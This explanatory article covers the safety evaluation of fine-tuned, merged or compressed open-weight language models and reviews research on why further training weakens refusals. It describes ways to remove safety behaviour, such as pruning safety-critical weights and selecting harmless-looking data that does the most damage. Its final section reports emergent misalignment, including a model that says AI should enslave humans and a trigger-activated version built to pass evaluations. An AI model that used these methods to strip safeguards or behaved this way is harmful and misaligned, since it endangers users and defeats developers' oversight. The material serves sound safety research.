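# Safety evaluation and re-alignment of AI models modified after release

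## What a released model is tested for, and what a modification leaves untested

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The companies that build these models usually train them to decline harmful requests and test them for dangerous behaviour before release. Some companies keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and change such an open-weight model.

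People mostly change models for ordinary reasons. A hospital may want letters in its own format, and a phone maker may need a version small enough for a handset. The parent model is the released model they start from, which its developer has trained for safety. A modified model is a copy whose weights someone has changed since the release, whether that person is a customer of the developer or a stranger. The parent's safety training and test results may no longer apply to the modified model. How much carries over depends on what the training did and what the tests examined.

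### From raw text to a finished model

A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, then uses layers of arithmetic to turn those numbers into a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights are the multipliers in that arithmetic. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* likens them to knobs and dials. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, open-weight models from August 2025, has roughly 120 billion weights. A refusal results from the combined values of a great many weights, not from a rule such as "decline requests for malware" written into any one of them.

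Training sets the weights, usually in three stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the fragment that came next becomes more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text, but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of example conversations written by people or other models. The model learns to respond like an assistant, and some of the examples show polite refusals.

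Preference training comes last. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. (A model that has learned from people's judgements can do the picking too.) From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score, set so that the larger the gap between two scores, the likelier it is that a judge would choose the higher one. The developer then trains the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

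average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The model in training is π, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the answers that π gives.

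The reward term pulls the model towards answers that judges prefer, including refusals where judges prefer those. The second term penalises drift because the reward model only estimates human judgement, and is reliable only for answers like those the judges saw. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd, badly written text that still scores well. β sets how far the model can drift for a given gain in reward.

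The optimal model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain harmful request 40% of the time and answers it 60% of the time, and the reward is 2 points higher for refusing than for answering. With β at 0.5, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and the optimal model refuses about 97% of the time. With β at 2, the factor is about 2.7, and the optimal model refuses 64% of the time.

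Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that preference training shifts probability among answers the reference model could already give. The harmful answer becomes rare but remains possible, and nothing in the objective removes the knowledge behind it from the weights.

Developers use several variants of this procedure and seldom publish their exact methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes the stage only as post-training and fine-tuning towards the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

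### What happens before release

A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 covers one set of weights that it offers as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the general public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed for customers Anthropic has vetted. The weights are closed, so the card cannot serve as a baseline for models that people download and modify, but it shows in some detail what a developer's safety evaluation involves.

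Much of this testing relies on two measures. The harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a model that refused every request would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero but be useless.

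Anthropic reports harmful compliance inversely, as the rate of harmless responses. It tested the model with harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. When queried directly, with no added instructions, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. The remaining 5.33% overstates full compliance because the grading was deliberately strict. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose but described how to make an injection safer. The grader counted such practical detail as a failure, even in responses that discouraged drug use.

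Every figure of this kind depends on where the evaluator draws such lines. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, found that estimates of harmful compliance for borderline answers depended heavily on which judge scored them. It also found that some model families give fewer harmful answers but refuse more harmless requests, while others do the opposite. A response's compliance and its harmfulness can also differ, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used a separate automatic judge to score each. The safety judgements became unreliable when a fine-tuned model's answers were incoherent, so gibberish can be rated safe.

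For this reason, some researchers use a wider set of measures. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, uses 12,538 test prompts from 15 public benchmarks and scores four things separately: harmful misuse, offensive hacking, excessive refusal, and general knowledge and reasoning. About a sixth of the prompts test only for excessive refusal.

For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy specialists describe an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user over many turns. The tested model passes if its behavior meets a rubric specific to the risk area throughout the conversation. On child safety, Fable 5.1 passed in 84% of conversations without added instructions, compared with 99.90% on single harmful requests in the same area.

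The specialists also read transcripts and noticed habits that a percentage doesn't show. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more likely than an earlier model to comply when a request was presented as academic work.

To judge what the model could do in the wrong hands, Anthropic had experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence develop catastrophic scenarios with its help. They scored the model's contribution from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts could supply), and the feasibility of each scenario separately. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was about as good as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. When panels this small disagree, much depends on the company's judgement.

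Crowd workers contribute too, by choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Outside firms attack the product with its safeguards in place. One firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with over 6,500 requests and never obtained a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, its testers obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model.

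According to the card, the biology and chemistry experts mostly worked with an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safety training, because refusals would have masked what the model knew. This bears directly on modified models because Anthropic applied results from one set of weights to another, calling the snapshot representative. That seems reasonable for a question about knowledge, when the same company made both versions and knows how they differ. Testing the snapshot would be a poor way to find out how often the final model refuses.

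Not every release receives the full testing programme. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it assessed the chemical and biological abilities of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 with automated tests alone, because the model is not at the frontier.

Anthropic then used the results to choose safeguards for Mythos 5.1, and it judged the weights fit for release together with those safeguards and the product's standing instructions. It was not fully confident whether the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it assumed the model would and added the protections its policy prescribes for that case. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, but still restricted access to some biology research. In cybersecurity, it placed the model in the lower of two risk tiers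 but also added blocks. Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses less often than Claude Opus 5, whose rate was 96.34%, but Anthropic released it, noting that the standing instructions largely made up for the difference.

### Protections outside the weights

A production system is a model as a company serves it, with everything that the company puts around it. The layers around Fable 5.1 are typical in kind, though probably not in number:

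- A system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.
- Automatic filters. For hacking requests, a small detector reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious traffic to a separate classifier model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces an older, less capable Claude model then answers in place of Fable 5.1.
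- Control over who gets in, such as verification programmes for biologists and security researchers who need more permissive versions.
- Monitoring and investigation after the fact, with a bug bounty for outsiders who report weaknesses and a plan for responding quickly to new ways around the safeguards.
- A usage policy. A company that hosts its own model can enforce one by suspending or closing accounts.
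- Security against theft of the weights, on which all the other layers depend.

In Anthropic's figures, the simplest layer, the system prompt of the consumer site claude.ai, raised the harmless response rate from 94.67% to 99.53% before any filters or monitoring. This cut failures by a factor of about eleven. Over-refusal rose from zero to 0.34%. The score on the long child-safety conversations rose from 84% to 100%.

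The second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards trained into its weights, and has no account that the developer could close. Hendrycks, Henderson and colleagues point out that people can modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight, and spread them irreversibly.

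A business that runs an open-weight model can build its own safeguards around it, and model developers have begun to release tools for doing so. OpenAI trained two further models from gpt-oss, called gpt-oss-safeguard, to label content according to a written policy the user provides. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) adds ready-made policies on teenage users, which developers can use to make such classifiers. These safeguards are all optional, and they are not included when someone copies the model's weights.

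The outer layers also depend partly on the weights. Engineers fit a detector of internal activity to one particular model, so changing that model's weights may make the detector less accurate, even if the same company keeps running both.

### The kinds of modification

| Kind | What happens to the weights | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on a smaller dataset moves them, or adds a small set of new weights beside them | To teach a task, a style or a language |
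| Weight edit | Someone computes a change to chosen weights and applies it directly, without a full round of training | To correct a fact, or to strengthen or weaken one behaviour |
| Merging | Someone combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them | To join the skills of several models cheaply |
| Compression | Someone stores each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or removes some weights (pruning) | To run the model on smaller or cheaper hardware |

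LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes a grid of weights, W, and trains two thin grids, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 add-on trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. People often combine these operations, and a model on a public download site may be a compressed merge of several fine-tuned models by different makers.

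None of the four routinely includes preference training. Merging and compression use no preference data at all, and standard fine-tuning only makes the answers in the new dataset more probable. The fine-tuning objective does not reward refusing a harmful request and, unless someone adds a penalty, does not discourage drifting away from the parent model. If the dataset consists of arithmetic problems, the training gives no direct weight to what the model does when someone asks for help with a crime. Refusals may survive such training, or they may weaken. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* gives examples of responses that went from safe to unsafe after regular fine-tuning.

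### Two gaps

A modified model can therefore have an evaluation gap, an alignment gap, or both. It has an evaluation gap if the safety tests people cite for it were run on different weights, normally the parent model's. It has an alignment gap if it received no preference training after the modification. People easily confuse the two because models uploaded by hobbyists often have both.

A modified model can have an alignment gap without an evaluation gap, as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b shows. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before publishing the weights, the company adversarially fine-tuned internal copies to see how much biological, chemical and hacking capability an attacker could bring out. It then ran its evaluations for severe risks on those copies. An internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even these versions did not reach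 the level that OpenAI calls High. OpenAI did not release them. Because the fine-tuning aimed for the reverse of alignment, the copies' alignment gap was as wide as OpenAI could make it, but they had no evaluation gap in the areas it examined because it tested the modified weights themselves.

A clinic might fine-tune the same parent model on its correspondence, then carefully apply preference training that includes harmful requests, and publish the result without testing it. This copy would have no alignment gap but a complete evaluation gap, because nobody would have measured how often it complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Testing would close the evaluation gap, but more testing would not have made OpenAI's hostile copies refuse harmful requests.

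A developer can also close the evaluation gap for its own derivatives by testing them directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) states that the company post-trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models from gpt-oss. OpenAI evaluated these models rather than relying on the results for gpt-oss. The evaluations, reported in its *Technical Report* (2025), cover disallowed content, attempts to get round the safeguards, false statements, and whether the models respect the ranking of instructions from different sources.

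Testing or retraining a modified model may close only part of a gap. The tests on the hostile copies of gpt-oss-120b covered weapons and hacking, but not how such a copy talks to a teenager about self-harm. Preference training can also fall short if it is too brief or its judges are careless.

Calling a model "unevaluated" describes the evidence about it and doesn't imply that it is unsafe. A compressed copy may refuse everything its parent refused, and a fine-tuned copy may refuse more sensibly than its parent did, even if nobody has checked either. Likewise, an alignment gap doesn't prove harm, because the modification may have left the parent's refusals intact, with nothing to restore. A fully evaluated model can also have a known weakness, as Fable 5.1 did. An untested copy's harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates are unknown, and a sensible estimate of them has to start from how the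 same kind of change has affected other models.

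## How further training weakens safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. To see how, it helps to start with what the training tries to achieve. On a dataset of requests and answers, it adjusts the parent's weights to make this loss as small as possible:

average over the dataset of −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

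As before, x is a request and π is the model in training, which here starts as a copy of the parent. The tokens (words or word fragments) of the dataset's answer to x are y₁, y₂ and so on. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9, so the loss falls as the dataset's answers become more probable.

Unlike the preference-training objective, this loss has no term for refusals or for drift. Two copies of a model that write equally good database queries have exactly the same loss on a dataset of database queries, even if one refuses to write malware and the other writes it on request.

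A training loss that doesn't measure refusals could just as well leave them unchanged, so the loss alone doesn't explain why they weaken. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different predictions about which models and data are at risk.

### Early measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

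Training on a few openly harmful examples raised this rate to about 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama. More troublingly, the rate also rose after a single pass through any of three datasets that no filter would catch. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images.

| Model | Benign training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
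|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. After training, both models were consistently less safe on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other categories. Larger and noisier updates generally weakened safety more, but extra passes through the data did not always. The researchers suspected that overfitted models had simply become worse at answering harmful requests.

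These results are from 2023 and cover two models that are now obsolete. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the parent model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the same three tasks. Training on chat summaries raised Llama's harmful-compliance rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on database queries raised Llama's rate to 15.4% and Gemma's to 2.8%, while school mathematics raised them only to 3.3% and 2.9%. Tests on Gemma alone would have suggested that ordinary fine-tuning is close to harmless.

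Newer studies still find that fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour, although in some experiments safety recovered or improved during fine-tuning. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) found that benign instruction data raised harmfulness scores in several of 11 categories, while openly harmful data raised them in nearly all. A good explanation has to account for the models and tasks where safety changes little as well as those where it collapses.

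### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Because each token depends on those before it, an answer that opens with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the model's behaviour in these opening tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment.

When given harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then tested the base models, which had no safety training, with and without a refusal opening already written for them. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without an opening and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with one, depending on the wording. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had apparently learned from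 pretraining alone how to continue a refusal, so safety training needed only to teach them to start one.

Researchers compared the predictions of aligned and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, which suggests that safety training had mainly changed how the models begin an answer. Such a change is fragile because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose safety training has cut the first factor to 0.001 and left the second at 0.9. The model then gives the harmful answer 0.09% of the time. If later training raises the first factor to 0.2, the figure becomes 18%, although the model's behaviour after the opening hasn't changed.

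The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds, so the examples contain no late refusals. Preference training uses answers the model itself produces, and once nearly all of those start with a refusal, hardly any have a harmful opening from which the model could learn to recover.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed predictions for the opening tokens of an answer most. At the start of training, those tokens had far higher loss than later ones, and far larger gradients, which determine how far each update moves the weights. Llama's harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few updates. The researchers consider early tokens a likely factor with benign data too. Answers in an ordinary dataset start on the task immediately, so training on them may also change predictions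 for the opening tokens. In support of this, training on chat summaries with a modified loss, which kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the parent model's, gave Llama a harmful-compliance rate of 3.2%, compared with 23.4% under the ordinary loss.

Shallowness can't be the whole explanation. Gemma's safety behaviour was just as concentrated in its opening tokens and relied just as much on stock phrases, yet benign training barely affected it. Training on openly harmful data did break it, at 81.6%. A shallow model therefore seems vulnerable to training that shifts its opening tokens, but not every dataset does this.

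Shallowness is an avoidable result of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimization, a form of preference training without a separate reward model, with a version that presents its examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. It was also more robust when someone supplied a harmful opening.

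*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports experiments that inserted the markers that normally introduce an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, then examined the model's internal state there. The state separated harmful text from harmless text more clearly when the markers were inserted deeper into the answer. The signal was much fainter at the ordinary words of the answer. A model can therefore have a usable internal signal that its answer is harmful and still continue. Safety training has a shallow effect on the model's behaviour, though perhaps a less shallow one on what it can detect.

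### Safety that depends on few weights

Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models for their importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered to refusals and little else. In a similar search of the ranks, the simple components that make up each grid of weights, the figure was about 2.5%.

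When the researchers removed the 3%, the share of harmful requests that the smaller model did not refuse rose from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six ordinary language tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Keeping that accuracy depended on sparing the weights that ordinary tasks also needed. When the researchers removed the weights most important to refusals without this exception, accuracy fell to about 35%, and the model lost much of its general ability along with its safety.

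Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when this small set of safety-critical weights is left unchanged. Wei and colleagues froze these weights and fine-tuned the rest on small samples of Alpaca. With the largest sample, the non-refusal rate was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with about two thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with the smallest sample, where the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

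(These rates look far worse than the 16.1% that Qi, Zeng and colleagues found for Alpaca, but the measures differ. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a recognisable refusal phrase as a failure, while the earlier figure includes only answers that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score.)

The sparse weights therefore explain why someone can remove safety behaviour so easily, but they explain much less about how further training weakens it. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the old safety mechanism and leave it largely intact. If so, protecting the original weights will never be enough, because training can produce the same unsafe behaviour by changing others.

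### A safe region around the parent

The set of all possible weights for a model can be pictured as a space with billions of dimensions, in which each point is one version of the model. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, explored the neighbourhood of four open-weight models: two Llamas, a Mistral and a Vicuna. From the parent's weights θ they moved in a random direction d and measured harmful compliance along the way:

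f(α) = S(θ + αd)

Here α is the distance moved, and S is the share of harmful test requests that the model doesn't refuse at that distance. The researchers scaled d to the size of the weights in each layer to make distances comparable.

Compliance with harmful requests hardly changed while the weights stayed within some distance of the parent's, then jumped almost like a step. Peng and colleagues call the flat area the safety basin. Ability in mathematics, history and policy instead peaked at the parent's weights and declined gradually in every direction. The models could still write fluently after they lost their safety behaviour, so the jump in compliance did not merely mark the point where they broke down.

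The researchers also tracked models during fine-tuning. Each pass through harmful data moved Llama 2 further from its starting point, and eventually out of the basin. When they mixed safe examples into the same data, the model stayed in the basin and kept its refusals. They did not run this test with purely benign data, but the basin could plausibly explain why one benign dataset barely affects safety while another weakens it a lot, since only the second may move the model out of the basin.

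*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The average safety score stayed at 0.9 or more. From this the paper derives a guaranteed minimum for the safety of a noisy version of the fine-tuned model, which depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. If the weights have moved only a little, the noisy versions of the original and fine-tuned models overlap, so their average scores can't differ much. The guarantee strengthens in proportion to the width of the basin, the region around the original weights where the model stays safe.

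The direction of a change matters as well as its distance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that, in a space this large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the path that training takes. A model might therefore stay safe under a lot of random noise but lose its safety behaviour after a small movement in one particular direction.

### How the weights move during benign fine-tuning

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model on unsafe answers and subtracted the original weights from the copy's to get a "danger direction". They made a "safety direction" in the same way, using a copy given additional preference training. Moving the original model along the danger direction made its answers less safe, and moving it along the safety direction made them safer.

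Then they fine-tuned three models on Alpaca and Dolly and measured, at every step, how far the weights had moved along each direction:

p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V / ‖V‖⟩

θ₀ is the starting point, θₜ is the model after t steps, and V is the direction in question. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which picks out the part of the movement that lies along V. In all six combinations of model and dataset, benign training carried the weights steadily along the danger direction. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or was slightly negative.

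Safety did not decline at the same pace as the drift along the danger direction. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, the drift first went from 0 to about 6 while a safety score from an automatic judge fell from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. A basin would produce roughly this pattern, with little change in safety over a long stretch and then a steep drop. Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved similarly, as did Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly, but the latter declined more evenly on Alpaca, so the steep drop isn't universal. Training on more data increased the drift and reduced safety. With Qwen3-8B, going from 3,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples lowered the final score from 3.8 to −0.3.

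The name "danger direction" may be slightly too strong. Wang and colleagues made the direction with the same kind of supervised training that they used for the benign runs, so some of the shared movement could reflect a general habit of answering any request, rather than anything specifically harmful. That habit would still weaken refusals, and it would fit a 2023 suggestion by Qi, Zeng and colleagues that training for helpfulness works against training for harmlessness. The steering experiments show that the direction matters for safety, but not what it represents.

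### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an earlier skill when they learn a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety as the earlier skill and the customer's task as the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the new task. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on mathematics, sentiment classification and code, the models complied with harmful requests more often, and the increase was larger when the training data also included harmful samples.

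If further training weakens safety behaviour through forgetting, methods that reduce forgetting should help. Alssum and colleagues adapted several such methods, and all of them led to less harmful compliance than standard fine-tuning. The most effective one stored harmful requests with the safe model's original outputs and reused them during the new training.

The success of rehearsal is only limited evidence for forgetting over the other accounts, because training the model on refusals again ought to help whether the damage comes from shallow openings, a narrow basin or drift in a bad direction. Forgetting is perhaps best understood as a description of the outcome, with one of the other accounts still needed to explain what changed inside the model. It also doesn't explain what the model reverts to. On this question, Wang and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) on "elasticity",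 the tendency of a fine-tuned model to revert towards its pretraining, which involved far more data than its safety training.

One version of the theory, in which fine-tuning simply undoes safety training, makes the distinct prediction that the weights should move back along the safety direction. Wang and colleagues found hardly any such movement, which fits better with the new routes that Wei and colleagues proposed. The test isn't decisive, because Wang and colleagues derived their safety direction from extra preference training on an already aligned model, and the original safety training may have moved the weights in a different direction.

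### Resemblance between datasets

The remaining explanation attributes the loss of safety to similarity between the safety-training data and the later fine-tuning data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-Tuning*, compared safety-training sets that resembled the fine-tuning data with sets that didn't. Models lost more of their safety when the two datasets were similar. Using dissimilar data reduced harmfulness scores by up to 10.33%. This may be because new examples similar to the old safety examples change the same internal features and so overwrite what the model learned from them, whereas unrelated examples mostly leave those features unchanged.

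Downstream developers rarely know what the parent model's safety data contained, so they cannot check before training whether their own data resembles it. The effect of this resemblance is also modest compared with the collapses in safety behaviour that other experiments report. The result is therefore good evidence that similarity between the datasets influences the damage, but weaker evidence that it causes most of it.

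He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked harmless examples by how closely the model's internal response to them matched its response to harmful training data. After training on a small set of the closest matches, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on the same number chosen at random. Many of the closest matches were lists or mathematics questions, which a person checking for harmful content would have had no reason to remove.

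New data could show both kinds of resemblance, overlapping with the old safety examples and with harmful ones. Checking for overlap with the parent model's safety data requires access to that data, but anyone with the weights can estimate how an example would change the model's behaviour.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

Wang and colleagues made exactly that estimate for every example in a dataset. For each one, they calculate the single small update that it would cause and compare that update with their danger and safety directions:

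risk(z) = Σₘ [⟨uₘ(z), dₘ⟩ − ⟨uₘ(z), sₘ⟩]

Here z is a training example and m is each part of the model that the training changes. The term uₘ(z) is the update to part m, scaled to a standard length, and dₘ and sₘ are the corresponding parts of the danger and safety directions. A high score means that learning from the example moves the weights more towards danger than towards safety. The score approximately measures how much more probable the example's answer is under the unsafe copy of the model than under the original, relative to the same gain under the safer copy.

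To test the score, Wang and colleagues split each ranking into five groups of 1,000 examples and trained a separate model on each group. On Dolly, Qwen3-8B's harmful-compliance rate was 71.27% after training on the riskiest group, then 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27%, and 2.55% for the progressively safer groups. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate fell from 79.82% for the riskiest group to 4.73% for the safest. The researchers chose training settings that would produce strong degradation, so these figures are useful for comparing the groups but not for estimating the effect of a typical customer's fine-tuning.

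The ranking was correct from top to bottom in 10 of 12 tests, which earlier methods rarely achieved. When He and colleagues' internal-response method ranked the Dolly groups for Qwen3-8B, the group it ranked riskiest led to 9.64% compliance and the middle group to 52.18%. Even on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model He and colleagues had used, the groups their method ranked riskiest produced rates of only about 5% to 22%. He and colleagues set out to find a small set of extreme examples, not to rank a whole dataset, so these findings don't refute their original result. They do suggest that what makes an example dangerous may differ between models and training runs.

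Wang and colleagues' own scores transferred better between models. Rankings from Qwen3-8B also ordered the groups correctly for the versions with 14 and 32 billion weights and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the Llama model, however, harmful compliance was still 28% after training on the group ranked safest. A company could score its data cheaply on a small model before training a large one, but a low score would not mean the data was safe.

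A much simpler baseline, an off-the-shelf reward model that scores only how safe each example's text looks, separated the riskiest and safest groups by an average of 43.76 percentage points, compared with 49.86 for the new method. It was poor at ordering the groups in between. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to benign data may therefore come from a minority of examples in Alpaca and Dolly that are not entirely benign. Removing those would be an easy first step, but it would miss examples that look harmless and still shift the model's weights towards unsafe behaviour.

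Wang and colleagues warn that the same ranking could help someone choose the harmless-looking data that does the most damage. A provider that screens customers' data only for harmful content would miss this data.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these accounts describe different stages of the same process, so they can all be true. Each example in the new dataset produces an update to the model's weights. Together, the updates move the model through weight space, and at some point this changes how it begins its answer to a harmful request. Resemblance and risk scores concern the examples, the safety basin concerns the movement through weight space, and shallow alignment concerns the change in how the answer begins.

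These explanations imply different ways to prevent the damage. Freezing the weights thought to carry safety mostly fails, which suggests that safety doesn't depend on a fixed set of weights. Wang and colleagues' results indicate that the direction of a change to the weights matters as well as its size, so a small change isn't necessarily safe. If shallow refusals are the root cause, a parent model with deeper refusals should withstand fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The resulting model lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on benign data. Fine-tuning on openly harmful data could still break its safety, although it complied less than the original in several cases.

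Depth therefore seems to give real but partial protection, and the direction of drift is currently the best-supported explanation of why fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety. The evidence for that explanation comes from open-weight models of modest size, with 7 or 8 billion weights in the main experiments. None of the explanations yet lets a developer predict, from the parent model and the dataset alone, how much a particular fine-tuning run will weaken safety.

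### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model answer more of the harmful requests it used to refuse, and it can also produce harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The training conversations contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

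The researchers then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a broader set of questions, fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. An open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, also showed the effect, but less often.

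In one control, training on secure code did not produce the behaviour, so coding data alone wasn't responsible. In another, the assistant gave the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer-security class. That model also stayed aligned. The behaviour apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant, which in the main experiment was quietly working against its user.

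A further control separates this effect from the loss of refusals. The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests. It readily complied but rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions. The insecure-code model, by contrast, still refused most harmful requests but volunteered hostile or dangerous ideas in ordinary conversation. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. Without the trigger it seemed normal, so an evaluator who didn't know about the trigger could easily have passed the model.

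Other groups soon reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent in 99% of cases. The effect appeared in three model families, in models with as few as half a billion weights, and with both full fine-tuning and a very small LoRA add-on. The first result is therefore unlikely to have been peculiar to GPT-4o or insecure code.

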